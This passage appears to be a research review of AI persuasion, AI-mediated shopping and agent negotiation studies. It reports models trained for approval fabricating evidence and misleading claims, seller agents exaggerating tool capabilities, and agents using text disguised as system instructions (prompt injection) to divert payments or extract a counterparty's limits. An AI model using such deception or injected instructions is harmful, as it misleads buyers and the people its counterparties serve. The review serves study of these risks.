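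The prosecutor invented more evidence when the juror was harder to persuade. The 4-billion-parameter model used false evidence in 73% of trials after training against a neutral juror, and in nearly all of them after training against a stubborn one. Not all of this was deliberate, since training also made the models less accurate when Wei and colleagues asked them whether their own invented claims were true.

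*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence with real people. In the study, 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with language models, again with no competing model in the conversation. In one treatment, a second model scored at least twelve possible replies at each turn and picked the one it predicted would be most persuasive. For the open-source models, this moved opinions by an extra 2.3 percentage points and cut the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points.

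So training on approval seems to be enough to cause this kind of harm, even without competition, though the outcome depends on the method. Hackenburg and colleagues also fine-tuned models to imitate the most persuasive conversations from an earlier round, which resembles rejection fine-tuning. Accuracy rose by 4.9 points, and persuasiveness didn't detectably change. Perhaps the imitated conversations came disproportionately from more accurate models.

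It is also unclear whether lying makes models more persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a model to use fabricated information, its claims became less accurate but no more persuasive. Persuasiveness rose with the number of factual claims, and the conditions that produced more claims also tended to produce less accurate ones. In the most persuasive conditions, models made about 22 checkable claims per conversation and got 30% of them wrong, compared with averages of 5.6 and 16%, so each conversation contained six or seven inaccurate claims instead of about one. In the experiment by Wei and colleagues, by contrast, the tactics associated with the largest shifts in the AI juror's belief included false evidence, along with some honest tactics such as logical argument. An AI juror may be too willing to accept whatever the prosecutor presents. If so, training on simulated audiences would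 lead models to lie more than training on real ones would.

Competition could still matter by giving each side a reason to keep training. On social media, Qwen won 55.4% of contests against its untrained self after rejection fine-tuning. The version trained with text feedback won 53.6% against the rejection fine-tuned version. If both sides end up using text feedback, they split the audience evenly again, but 4.79% of posts contain disinformation, up from 1.66% before training. El and Zou didn't train rivals in turn, so this sequence is an extrapolation from their pairwise results. It also doesn't hold for Llama, whose text-feedback version did slightly worse than its rejection fine-tuned version on the same task.

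In *Evolving Deception* (2026), competing agents revised their own strategies with the sole aim of winning bids, and they drifted towards deception. Honest strategies could also win, but they needed more elaborate rhetoric, and deceptive ones carried over better to new settings. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) tests the effect of competition more directly by comparing each of twelve models with and without rivals, but it doesn't train any of them to win.

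### Attempts to keep persuasive models honest

Telling a model to be honest doesn't do much. El and Zou instructed their models throughout to stay faithful to the source. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) tested six wordings of an honesty instruction on AI merchants in a simulated marketplace, from a polite request to an ethical appeal. Under pressure to win, merchants still fabricated in 43% to 93% of cases, compared with 82% to 99% without an instruction. Only a warning about a penalty to the merchant's reputation helped much. It brought GPT-4.1-mini down to 48% and Gemini-2.5-Flash to 43%, but left two other models above 70%.

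Wei and colleagues had more success by changing what they rewarded. Giving the prosecutor a list of acceptable and unacceptable tactics helped at first, as did fine-tuning it on clean examples, but most of the benefit faded as persuasion training continued. The models sometimes identified a tactic as off limits in their written reasoning just before using it. Training them to detect fabrications made them nearly perfect at it but hardly any more honest.

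A direct penalty for each forbidden tactic cut the use of such tactics by more than half, but it also made the prosecutor less persuasive. With the penalty, training increased the shift in the juror's belief by about a quarter. Without it, the shift grew by about 75% for the smaller model and more than doubled for the larger. Combining the penalty with clean examples from a stronger model reduced forbidden tactics further and recovered some of the lost persuasiveness. The prosecutor was still less persuasive than without the penalty, so a firm could lose customers if it adopted the penalty and its rivals didn't.

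Companies that sell access to models can impose some limits on all their users. When El and Zou tried to fine-tune GPT-4o mini through OpenAI's service, OpenAI rejected the election job but accepted the ones for sales and social media. Anyone with the right hardware can avoid such checks by using a downloadable model, and each of El and Zou's training runs took only an hour or two on a single high-end chip.

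### What happens with real audiences

El and Zou tested their sales pitches on people as well as on simulated shoppers based on film characters. They showed 38 participants pairs of pitches for 49 products and asked which would make them more likely to buy. Participants preferred the pitch from Llama trained with text feedback in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%. The simulated shoppers had preferred it 55.9% of the time.

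The test covers one model, one training method and one task. The 925 answers are not independent, because they come from the same 38 people judging the same 49 pairs, so the evidence is weaker than El and Zou's *p*-value of 0.00016 implies. More importantly, the test checks only the gain from training, not the harms. At a misrepresentation rate of 2.6%, about one of the 49 trained pitches would have been misleading, far too few to show whether people like misleading pitches or recognize them as misleading. *Training For Engagement Can Degrade Alignment*, a commentary on the paper, calls the small number of simulated personas a significant limitation, and the test with people does not address that limitation for the harms.

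In *How Persuasive Are LLMs in the Wild?*, El Fraihi, Amieur and colleagues (2026) ran live advertisements on Meta's platforms with text that language models had tailored to four demographic groups. Tailoring didn't significantly increase engagement, and for some groups it reduced it. The advertisements' appeal in surveys sometimes didn't match how people responded to them online, so stated preferences are an uncertain guide to what people do.

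In field studies, AI-made images seem to do about as well as human-made ones. *AI in disguise* (Exner, Hartmann and colleagues, 2025) used data from Taboola, which places advertisements on news sites. In the summer of 2023, people clicked on 0.76% of the advertisements they saw with AI-generated images and 0.65% of those with human-made images. Because advertisers choose when to use AI, Exner and colleagues also compared images that the same advertiser had launched on the same day in the same campaign, and the difference disappeared. AI images did better than human-made ones only if they didn't look like AI.

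Later systems may do better. NYU Stern's *The AI Advertising Paradox* (2025) summarises a study in which advertisements made entirely by AI got up to 19% more clicks than those made by human experts. Telling people that AI had made an advertisement cut clicks by 31.5%, so advertisers have a strong reason not to disclose it.

Even when AI images only match human-made ones, they change the contest because their lower cost lets every advertiser produce more, as cheaper messages did in the example of the two car dealers. Exner and colleagues estimate that an AI image costs orders of magnitude less than a human-made one.

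Meta has trained a model on real audiences, much as El and Zou trained theirs on simulated ones. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes AdLlama, which suggests rewordings of an advertiser's text. Meta collected pairs of past advertisements that differed only in wording and treated the one with more clicks as the better one. It used these pairs to train a second model to score new text, then trained AdLlama to write text that scores highly.

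In a ten-week test in 2024, Meta randomly assigned 34,849 US advertisers either AdLlama or a model that only imitated well-written advertisements. AdLlama raised the share of views that led to a click from about 3.1% to 3.3%, a relative gain of 6.7%. It also led advertisers to create about 20 ad variations each instead of 17. Advertisers had to approve each suggestion before it ran, which may have caught some false claims. Jiang and colleagues report clicks but not accuracy, so their test can't show whether AdLlama's wording was less truthful.

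It also doesn't show how much of the gain would remain if every advertiser had AdLlama. The two groups were advertising to Facebook users at the same time, so some of the extra clicks may have been taken from advertisers with the older model. If so, giving AdLlama to everyone would raise clicks by less than 6.7%.

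## Sellers' agents that pitch to buyers' agents

AdLlama wrote ads for people, but when a shopper leaves the choice to an AI assistant, sellers have to persuade the assistant instead. The assistant can read forty messages in an evening without taking up the shopper's time, but the shopper can still end up with a worse purchase. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) reports that 30% to 45% of US consumers use generative AI to research and compare products, and that about 23% made an AI-assisted purchase in December 2025. Many of these buyers presumably still made the final choice themselves, and most of the evidence on fully delegated shopping comes from simulations.

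### A market with agents on both sides

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) simulated a market in which every customer and business had its own language-model agent. The businesses were fictional contractors and Mexican restaurants, and the larger markets had 100 customers and 300 businesses.

A customer's agent receives a request, such as one for a plate of crispy flautas from somewhere with outdoor seating and live music. It writes a search query and gets back the names and descriptions of some businesses. It has to message them to learn their prices and amenities, and businesses can't approach customers first. A business's agent answers from its own records and can send a proposal listing items and prices. The customer's agent accepts a proposal by paying for it.

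A purchase counts as a success only if it meets every requirement. The customer's gain is

$$U = V F - P,$$

where *P* is the price, *F* is 1 for a complete match and 0 otherwise, and *V* is twice the average price of the items. If flautas cost $11 on average, a complete match at $10 is worth $12 to the customer, and a $10 plate at a restaurant without live music is worth −$10. Bansal and colleagues add up these gains to get consumer welfare, which leaves out the businesses' profits.

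Search quality mattered a great deal. When a perfect search gave agents the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible welfare. With ordinary keyword search, the commercial models did less well but still beat a shopper who buys from the cheapest restaurant with the right dishes without checking its amenities.

As the list of results grew from three to 100, welfare fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (set to minimal reasoning) and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most agents contacted only a few of the businesses they found. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them, but agents that contacted more businesses didn't get better outcomes.

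### Taking the first offer

Bansal and colleagues suspect that longer lists hurt partly because agents took the first offer they received. If an agent writes to many unsuitable restaurants, the first reply is more likely to come from one of them. The first proposal won between 60% and 100% of the time, depending on the model and market, while the third often had almost no chance of winning. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the first proposal every time in some conditions. Bansal and colleagues describe the first proposal's advantage as 10- to 30-fold, but it was smaller for GPT-4.1, which chose contractors' first proposals 60% of the time and their third proposals 13.3% of the time.

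An assistant that accepts the first offer loses money only when a better one is on its way. Suppose South's agent offers the shopper a car for $34,000 within a second, and North's agent offers an equivalent one for $32,500 a minute later. An assistant that buys immediately loses $1,500, and North learns that it should have replied faster rather than charged less. Bansal and colleagues warn of "an arms race for response speed". They didn't observe one, because the businesses in their simulation never learned from earlier sales.

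Developers may be able to train the habit away. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026) shows transcripts of an agent that sells to one of three buyers. Before training, the agent pursued whichever buyer made the highest opening offer and captured 1.5% of the available surplus. After training, it tested all three buyers before settling and captured 84.7%. The transcripts are illustrative and show a seller haggling over price, so they are only weak evidence about shopping assistants. A developer could also just make the assistant wait for several offers.

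### What sways an AI shopper

Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built a mock online shop to test which features of a listing affect an agent's choice. The agent sees eight products in two rows of four and buys one. For each of eight categories, including toothpaste and washing machines, the researchers generated 500 versions of the page, randomly varying the products' positions, prices, ratings, review counts and labels such as "Sponsored". This let them separate the effect of a label or position from the appeal of the product itself.

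They then fitted a standard model of choice. Each product *j* has a score *U*ⱼ, which adds up the effects of its position, labels, price, rating and reviews, plus a constant for the product. The probability that the agent buys it is

$$P_j = \frac{e^{U_j}}{\sum_{k=1}^{8} e^{U_k}} .$$

The table applies their estimates to a product that an agent would otherwise buy 10% of the time. The price and position rows are calculated here from the published coefficients, with the other products' scores held fixed.

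| Change to the listing | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price 10% lower | 11.6% | 11.6% | 12.3% |
| Rating 0.1 higher (out of 5) | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| Top row instead of bottom row | 27.4% | 24.0% | 13.5% |
| "Overall Pick" label | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |

So an extra tenth of a star helped a seller more than a 10% price cut, and with two of the three models, a place in the top row helped more than either. For Claude Sonnet 4, the top row adds 1.224 to a product's score and each unit of log price subtracts 1.623. A seller that moved into the top row could therefore multiply its price by *e*^(1.224/1.623), or about 2.1, and sell as often as before. This probably extrapolates too far from the model, but it gives an idea of what a platform could charge for the position.

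GPT-4.1 favoured the first column, Claude Sonnet 4 the middle two and Gemini 2.5 Flash the last two. Telling the agents to ignore position did little to reduce this bias, and position still mattered when they read a plain list instead of a web page. In a later poster with the same title, Besbes, Kanoria and colleagues report the same general pattern with Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview.

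Sellers have more control over wording than over position. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, measured the value of a sentence by adding it to one of two matched products and raising that product's price until the model chose it only half the time. With GPT-4o, a claim to be the best-selling product, chosen by over 10,000 customers, offset a 12.9% higher price, and a recommendation from audio experts offset 19.8%. With Claude Sonnet, the same sentences offset 1.8% and 1.6%, partly because that model reacts so strongly to price. A product's popularity can be evidence of its quality, so being swayed by such a claim isn't necessarily a mistake.

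Outright dishonesty worked mainly on weaker models. Bansal and colleagues tested false credentials, invented popularity, alarming claims about competitors, and text disguised as instructions to the customer's agent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly all of it. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly did too, but the more forceful disguised instructions had some effect on Gemini. With GPT-4o and two small open models, such instructions often diverted every payment to the dishonest business.

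### Sellers rewrite their listings

A seller can gain from an agent's preferences without tricks like these. In another experiment, Allouah and colleagues gave a seller's AI a screenshot of the shop, one product's features and the sales of all eight products. They asked it to rewrite that product's description for the buyer's model without inventing features. They ran 200 purchases before the rewrite and 200 after, with the products in the same shuffled positions both times.

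The product's market share rose by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4, 5.6 with GPT-4.1 and 4.8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Most rewrites made no detectable difference, but six of the 24 combinations of product category and model showed significant gains, the largest of which was 23.6 points for an iPhone case. These gains came at the expense of the other seven sellers, who had no chance to respond.

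In *Toolflation*, Tang, Bai and colleagues (2026) let every seller respond, using AI models from 2026. They took 20 real data-collection tools from an online store, ten for Amazon and ten for Instagram, which fetch facts such as a product's price or an account's follower count. They ran every tool on every target beforehand, so they knew which tools could answer each of the 360 questions per platform. On Amazon, the best tool could answer 92% of the questions and four tools could answer none.

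Each tool had a seller agent that could rewrite the tool's description, in up to 300 characters, before each of nineteen rounds. The agent saw a real output from its own tool, all the current descriptions and how often buyers had chosen each tool. Its only instruction was to get its tool chosen more often. The buyers, the coding agents Claude Code and Codex, saw only the descriptions.

In all twenty markets, the sellers eventually claimed that their tools returned more kinds of data than the original descriptions listed. In the sixteen markets where the sellers were Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Grok 4.6 or DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, most of the added claims matched output the sellers had seen. Buyers in these markets did about as well as before, and in eleven of them they did better, presumably because fuller descriptions helped them tell good tools apart. This resembles the eyeglass sellers' informative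 advertising.

With Gemini 3.8 Flash as the seller, about half the claims had no support in the output the seller had seen. Sellers also copied the most popular descriptions until all the descriptions were much alike. Buyers then chose the first tool listed 61% to 79% of the time, though the order was random. Their success rate fell from 89% to about 30% on Amazon, where a random choice would succeed 28% of the time, and from 77% to 40% on Instagram. This is close to the theoretical prediction that an audience learns nothing from rival persuaders who can make up their evidence.

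Such a collapse is probably more likely in this setting than in a real shop. Buyers saw no ratings or company names and started each question with no memory, so a tool that never worked couldn't get a bad reputation. All ten sellers in a market also used the same model, so the experiment doesn't show whether one dishonest seller could lead nine more careful ones to do the same.

### How far the escalation has gone

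Real sellers are already adapting to AI shoppers. *Retailers tap AI shopping traffic but fight to keep customer data* (McLymore, 2026) reports that Walmart, Ulta Beauty and Wayfair have updated their websites so that their products rank highly in chatbot searches. *AI forces retailers, brands to rethink their product pages* (Modern Retail, 2026) reports that AI bot traffic to retail sites grew more than fivefold from 2024 to 2025. Only simulations, such as that of Tang and colleagues, have shown the next step, in which sellers copy what works for their rivals.

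In principle, the developers of buyers' agents then patch the weaknesses that sellers exploit. Newer models seem harder to fool, as the contrast between GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 suggests, but no study here shows that developers improved them in response to sellers. Updates can also replace one bias with another. Allouah and colleagues found that when Google moved Gemini 2.5 Flash from preview to official release, the model's preference switched from the bottom row to the top, and sales shifted substantially between products.

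The third step, in which sellers adapt again to the patched buyer, is an inference, because Tang and colleagues' sellers adapted for nineteen rounds while the buyers stayed the same. The inference is reasonable, since sellers can easily test new wording against an updated model and the model's preferences may have changed. Buecheler and colleagues cite earlier work in which sellers' attacks on AI search assistants created something like a prisoner's dilemma. Each seller had a reason to attack, but as attacks increased, the assistants recommended every product less often.

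Adding one sentence that asked sellers to claim only what their tools return greatly reduced exaggeration by Gemini 3.8 Flash. But sellers write their own instructions, so a seller that profits from exaggeration can leave that sentence out. Tang and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, having platforms publish records of what each tool returns, since platforms can see the tools running. Buyers could then check sellers' claims, and a seller with a good tool would have evidence that its rivals couldn't copy.

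### Who pays

Shoppers lose out when their agent chooses something worse, and in Tang and colleagues' worst markets they lost most of the benefit of having an agent choose. Some shoppers can lose even if nobody lies. In the model by Guo and colleagues, an assistant shows each shopper the two products that suit them best and lets them choose. Someone who used to choose a premium product over a budget one might now see the premium product beside a middling one. The premium product's extra cost then looks large next to the smaller difference in quality. Some shoppers switch and end up worse off, although the premium product is still available and has become cheaper. Shoppers as a group still gain in these cases.

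Sellers with good products can lose sales to sellers that describe theirs better. In seven of the ten combinations of seller model and platform that Tang and colleagues tested, the most capable tool lost at least ten percentage points of market share. On Amazon its share fell from about 63% to 11% when Gemini 3.8 Flash wrote the descriptions, but rose to 70% when Claude Opus 5 did. The lost sales went to other capable tools when exaggeration was mild, but when it was severe, tools that could answer almost nothing won a quarter to two fifths of the choices. The standard contest model doesn't predict this lasting shift because it assumes equally matched rivals, whereas here the sellers of useless tools had the most to gain once descriptions stopped being informative.

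People who shop without an agent could also be worse off, but there is less evidence for this. They may read descriptions written to persuade a model, and if a seller raises its posted price because agents will accept it, they face the higher price too. None of these experiments included such shoppers, and Huang and Xiao found no clear extra cost to them in a car-rental simulation. In November 2025, McLymore reported in *As AI reshapes shopping, US retailers try to change how they're seen* that some retailers were building separate sites for AI agents, which could at least leave the pages people read unchanged.

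## Tournaments and simulated shops where agents haggle

A shopping assistant that takes the first offer never learns whether the seller would have accepted less. Several research groups have studied agents that haggle, in one case across more than 180,000 negotiations. Most of these experiments use invented goods and fixed payoffs, so researchers can calculate exactly how much money each agent won, gave away or missed out on.

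### Bargaining over a used chair

A *walk-away option* is what a negotiator gets if there is no deal. A *reservation price* is the worst price the negotiator would accept. The walk-away option normally sets the reservation price. For example, a buyer who can get the same thing elsewhere for $120 shouldn't pay more than that.

For *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues ran a competition at MIT that included a negotiation over the price of a used chair. The seller could return the chair to a store for $40, and the buyer could get a similar one from a store for $120, so the surplus from a deal was $80. At a price of $80, each side gains $40 compared with walking away. At $110, the seller gains $70 and the buyer $10. If they don't agree, neither gains anything.

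The agents didn't always keep to sensible reservation prices. One seller, called The Art of the Deal, turned down $125 and then $120, held out for $140, and ended up with the store's $40. Another, Therapist 2.0, sold the chair and a small cushion for $126, although the buyer could have paid $120 at the store.

Haggling over the price only divides the $80. To enlarge it, the two sides need another term to trade, such as delivery, just as a quick closing enlarged the surplus in the car example.

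### Warm agents and dominant ones

The competition took place in early 2025. Its 278 participants, from more than 40 countries, wrote instructions for negotiating agents. Every agent ran on the same small OpenAI model, GPT-4o mini, so any difference in results came from the instructions or from chance.

In the preliminary round, 254 agents haggled over a used table. In the final round, 197 agents played the chair game and negotiated a job contract and a rental contract. Each agent met every other agent twice in each game, once in each role. The contracts had several terms, each worth a different number of points to each side, and an agent that failed to reach a deal got 500 points. Vaccaro and colleagues ranked agents on the value they won for themselves, the value the two sides created together, how satisfied the counterparty was and how few messages they needed.

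Afterwards, GPT-4.5 scored each set of instructions from 0 to 100 for warmth (friendliness and empathy) and for dominance (firmness in pursuing one's own interests). The same instructions could score high on both. The table, calculated from the published regressions, shows how much more or less an agent won on average if its instructions scored 50 points higher on one trait.

| Game | Warmth, all negotiations | Warmth, deals only | Dominance, all negotiations | Dominance, deals only |
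|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table | +$6 | −$6 | no clear effect | no clear effect |
| Chair | +$3 | no clear effect | +$3 | +$4 |
| Job contract | +112 points | −33 points | no clear effect | +28 points |
| Rental contract | +226 points | −90 points | no clear effect | no clear effect |

Warm agents won more overall because they reached more deals, although their terms were usually a bit worse. The benefit of reaching more deals was larger in the contract games because each side lost so many points when talks failed. A typical rental deal gave each side about 2,700 points, compared with 500 for no deal, and 37% of rental negotiations failed. In the chair game, 32% failed, although every pair had $80 to share.

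Vaccaro and colleagues also found that warm agents created more value. This is mostly because warm agents reached more deals. Job contracts were worth about 4,300 points to the two sides combined, almost regardless of who negotiated them, with a standard deviation of 87. The competition therefore provides much more evidence about which agents reach agreement than about which are good at finding trades that enlarge the surplus.

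The evidence on dominance is less consistent than the paper's summary suggests. Dominance clearly helped in the chair game, and in the job game once there was a deal, but not in the other two games. Vaccaro and colleagues also conclude that dominance increases the risk of failure. But in the regressions for the separate games, an agent's own dominance had no significant effect on whether it reached a deal, and its counterparty's dominance had a significant effect only in the table game. In an extreme case, other agents routinely walked away from the agent called The Art of the Deal, according to MIT Sloan's *Even AI won’t tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026).

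Participants chose how warm to make their agents, so these findings don't show that adding warmth to a given set of instructions would improve its results. People who included empathy may also have written better instructions in other ways. The two traits explain only about 0.2% of the variation in what agents won in individual chair negotiations, though they matter more for an agent's average over hundreds of negotiations.

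Among people, *Communicating with Warmth in Distributive Negotiations Is Surprisingly Counterproductive* found that a tough, firm style earned more money than a warm one when the opening offers were the same. That fits the results for agents that reached a deal, at least when they were negotiating over the table. In *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, Jared Curhan, one of the competition's organisers, told Walsh that warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives, since that side may keep negotiating however badly the other behaves.

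Among the 157 participants who entered both rounds and could be compared, the second agents were on average less warm and more dominant than the first. Participants made this change after seeing how they had done against everyone else, even though warmth, not dominance, had been associated with higher winnings in the first round. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that competitive pressure caused the shift. If so, people may escalate because they expect toughness to win, even when the results they have seen suggest otherwise.

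### Tactics that only work between machines

The overall winner, NegoMate, had instructions to reason at length before negotiating. It worked out its goals, its limits and the other side's likely priorities, and hid this reasoning from its counterparty. Negotiation teachers have for decades advised people to prepare this way, but few would do it that carefully nearly 400 times in a row. NegoMate won the most points in the contract games and still left its counterparties more satisfied than almost any other agent did.

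A different agent, Inject+Voss, sent messages that looked like instructions from the system running the negotiation, and these got some opponents to reveal the worst deal they would accept. It was among the best at winning money for itself but ranked in the bottom 12% for counterparty satisfaction, which hurt its overall standing only because the organisers chose to score satisfaction. In a single sale between strangers, the cheated side may never find out, and the agent's principal keeps the money.

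Disguised instructions may work less well on agents now, since newer models in Microsoft's simulated marketplace mostly resisted the ones that took over GPT-4o. But agents can also lose money without anyone tricking them.

### What a better model wins

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, studied capability gaps between models in simulated shops. They collected 100 real products, including cars, electronics and houses, and used 50 in the main experiment. Each of nine models played both buyer and seller against every model, including itself. Both sides knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost, which GPT-4o had estimated. The buyer's agent had a budget and instructions to pay as little as possible.

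OpenAI's o3 was the best overall at moving the price in its favour, and GPT-3.5 was the worst as both buyer and seller. Larger versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 got better prices than smaller ones. But o3 closed fewer deals than average and didn't make the most money. GPT-4.1 earned 13.3 times as much total profit as GPT-3.5, and DeepSeek-R1 earned 12 times as much, both by combining decent margins with a decent number of sales. GPT-4o-mini had the highest margin per sale but lost so many sales that its total profit suffered.

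The seller's model mattered more than the buyer's. The best and worst buyers' discounts differed by only 2.6 percentage points against a GPT-3.5 seller, while the choice of seller changed the discount by up to 14.9 points against a GPT-3.5 buyer. On a car listed at $35,000, those gaps are about $900 and $5,200. The comparison holds only for a weak opponent, and it may partly reflect how readily GPT-3.5 gives discounts to anybody. Still, it suggests that a dealer would have more to gain than a shopper from buying a better agent.

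Zhu and colleagues varied the buyer's budget from 120% of the retail price down to 80% of the wholesale cost. At the lowest budget, no deal is acceptable to both sides, and the agents should walk away. Buyers sometimes exceeded their budgets anyway, and sellers sometimes sold below cost. Some buyers offered more than the retail price. Other pairs got stuck and talked until they ran out of rounds.

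In a less obvious failure, buyer agents with large budgets settled sooner and got smaller discounts on the same products, even though they had the same instruction to find the lowest price. So a shopper who tells an assistant the most she can afford may end up paying more, even if the assistant never reveals the figure to the seller.

Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, measure more clearly how often agents accept bad deals. They ran 9,840 negotiations over supply contracts, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. Only the buyer knew how strong demand was. Each contract set a quantity, which determined the two firms' combined profit, and a total payment, which divided that profit between them. An agent could therefore negotiate one well and the other badly.

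The weakest tier of models accepted a contract that lost money for one of the firms in 19.2% of negotiations. The middle tier did so in 0.6% and the strongest tier in none. The strongest tier also created more value, capturing 98.9% of the best possible surplus compared with 91.0% for the weakest tier, before counting any cost of delay.

In Liang and Xu's experiment, agents took 2.98 rounds on average, against a theoretical benchmark of 1.25, and the extra rounds reduced the surplus by between 21% and 34% of its maximum. But this loss comes from a discount the experiment applies to each round. Two AI agents can exchange three rounds of offers very quickly, and Liang and Xu describe the discount as a stress test rather than an estimate of real losses from waiting.

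More capable models did not reliably get the larger share. When models negotiated with copies of themselves, buyers got an average of 40% of the surplus with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's. Similar patterns appeared when models from different companies negotiated with each other. Alibaba's strongest model kept only 27% as a seller, less than any other strong model. Google's got 67% as a buyer and 48% as a seller.

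Alibaba's model was highly capable by other measures, so skill alone doesn't explain the difference. The model apparently tends to concede as a seller. A firm can't learn this from a general ranking of models. It would have to test the model in the role it will play, and again when the developer updates it.

The format of the conversation also changed how the agents split the surplus. With GPT-5-mini on both sides, buyers got 41.9% of the surplus when the agents could talk and 51.3% when they could exchange only numerical offers. The arguments evidently helped sellers more than buyers, even though the same model argued both sides.

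### Knowing the other side's limit

Negotiators often fail to agree because neither knows what the other would accept. In *Who Should Know What?*, Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) tested whether telling both agents everything would solve this problem. They used ten models and instructed each agent to maximise its own gains. In most of the experiments, the agents were separate copies of the same model.

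Erdogan and colleagues show three conversations in which two copies of Claude Sonnet 5 swap goods in the same market. The agents captured 50% of the possible gains when each knew only its own values. They captured 100% with partial disclosure, where each also learned which good the other preferred, and 75% with full disclosure, where each learned exactly how much each good was worth to the other.

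An invented example that fits these percentages shows what can go wrong. Agent A has two units of good X, each worth 3 to A and 5 to B. Agent B has two units of good Y, each worth 4 to A and 2 to B.

| Swap | A gains | B gains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One X for one Y | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Two X for two Y | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| One X for two Y | 5 | 1 | 6 |

If A knows only that B prefers X, the obvious proposal is to swap everything. If A knows B's exact values, it can see that B would still gain by giving up two Y for one X. A then asks for that trade instead, so A gets 3 more and B gets 5 less. Erdogan and colleagues call such a counteroffer extractive. In markets that gave the second agent more opportunity to make these counteroffers, GPT-6 Sol made 0.63 per negotiation with partial disclosure and 1.50 with full disclosure.

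The third setting was a double auction with three buyers and three sellers. Everyone names one price at the same time and cannot revise it. The auction pairs the highest bid with the lowest offer to sell, then the next highest with the next lowest, and so on. A pair trades at the midpoint of its two prices if the buyer's price is at least the seller's. Under partial disclosure, the agents learn how the buyers rank by value and the sellers by cost.

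The table shows the share of the maximum possible gains that agents realised in these two settings.

| Setting and model | Partial disclosure | Full disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Swaps: GPT-6 Sol | 97.7% | 90.8% |
| Swaps: GPT-5.1 | 97.2% | 88.4% |
| Swaps: Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.1% | 85.6% |
| Swaps: GPT-6 Luna | 68.9% | 79.0% |
| Auctions: GPT-5.1 | 98.9% | 91.0% |
| Auctions: Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.6% | 92.0% |
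| Auctions: Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97% | 78% |
| Auctions: Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6% | 64.1% |
| Auctions: Grok 4.7 | 97.4% | 62.1% |

In the swaps, full disclosure helped the two models that had been missing good trades without it. The other two were already close to the maximum, so they could use the extra information for little except competing over shares.

The auctions failed because agents who knew each other's valuations named prices too far apart to trade. Suppose a buyer values something at $100 and a seller can supply it for $60. If neither knows the other's figure, the buyer might offer $85 and the seller might ask for $75, and they trade at $80. If both know both figures, the buyer may offer $65 and the seller may ask for $95, so they don't trade and the $40 surplus is lost. This is close to the mutual stubbornness that Hadfield and Koh worried about. With Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7,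 the auction still matched buyers and sellers who could have produced more than 99% of the possible gains, but the prices they had named stopped many of them from trading.

A second chance to name a price would probably have saved many of these trades. When one buyer and one seller could exchange up to six messages, Grok 4.7 agreed 80% of the time with partial disclosure, which here meant knowing only whether a profitable deal existed. With full disclosure it agreed every time. But the agreements became far more lopsided. Erdogan and colleagues score a division by

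$$W = 4s(1-s),$$

where *s* is the seller's share of the surplus, so an even split scores 1 and a split of 90 to 10 scores 0.36. Grok 4.7's agreements averaged 0.89 with partial disclosure and 0.17 with full disclosure. A split of roughly 96 to 4 scores 0.17.

Moving first was a large advantage for some models. With two messages, one agent makes an offer and the other can only take it or leave it. GPT-5.1 sellers with full information got 97.3% of the surplus when they made the offer and 0.4% when they received it. With six messages, these shares were 74.5% and 32.6%, so most of the first mover's advantage came from the other side being unable to make a counteroffer.

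Full disclosure helps when good trades are hard to find. With ten kinds of goods to swap instead of two, nine of the ten models achieved more of the possible gains under full disclosure, and the tenth did about the same. GPT-5.1's share of the possible gains rose from 63.8% to 80.4%. Erdogan and colleagues also gave the agents' exact values to a mediator, which proposed deals to maximise the total gain that either agent could refuse. Outcomes were nearly the best possible in markets where agents negotiating directly had done better with less information. A mediator that sees both sides' limits would need to be trustworthy, and a platform that earns a percentage of the price might not be.

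### One side upgrades, then the other

In the standard contest model, an upgrade helps whoever makes it first, and the advantage disappears once the other side follows. Making an agent more dominant in the chair game works much the same way. Among completed deals, 50 extra points of dominance shifted the price by about $4 in that agent's favor, at its counterparty's expense. If both agents gain 50 points, neither gets a better price. The two effects must cancel out because the price only divides a fixed $80.

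Better models, by contrast, can also enlarge the surplus. Liang and Xu's results with two OpenAI models, of which GPT-5.2 is the stronger, let us follow an upgrade in steps.

| Buyer's agent | Seller's agent | Buyer's share | Seller's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | GPT-5-mini | 41.9% | 58.1% |
| GPT-5-mini | GPT-5.2 | 35.2% | 64.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | 37.9% | 62.1% |

The seller gains 6.7 points by upgrading first. The buyer recovers 2.7 points by upgrading too, so it has a reason to follow, but its share is still smaller than before either upgraded. To break even, the buyer would need the total surplus to grow by about 10.6%, and the surplus captured grew by 8.7% between the weakest and strongest tiers in the whole study. This comparison is rough because it sets an average over many models against three pairings, and differences of a few points could be noise. Still, on these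 figures the seller benefits when both upgrade, and the buyer roughly breaks even or loses a little.

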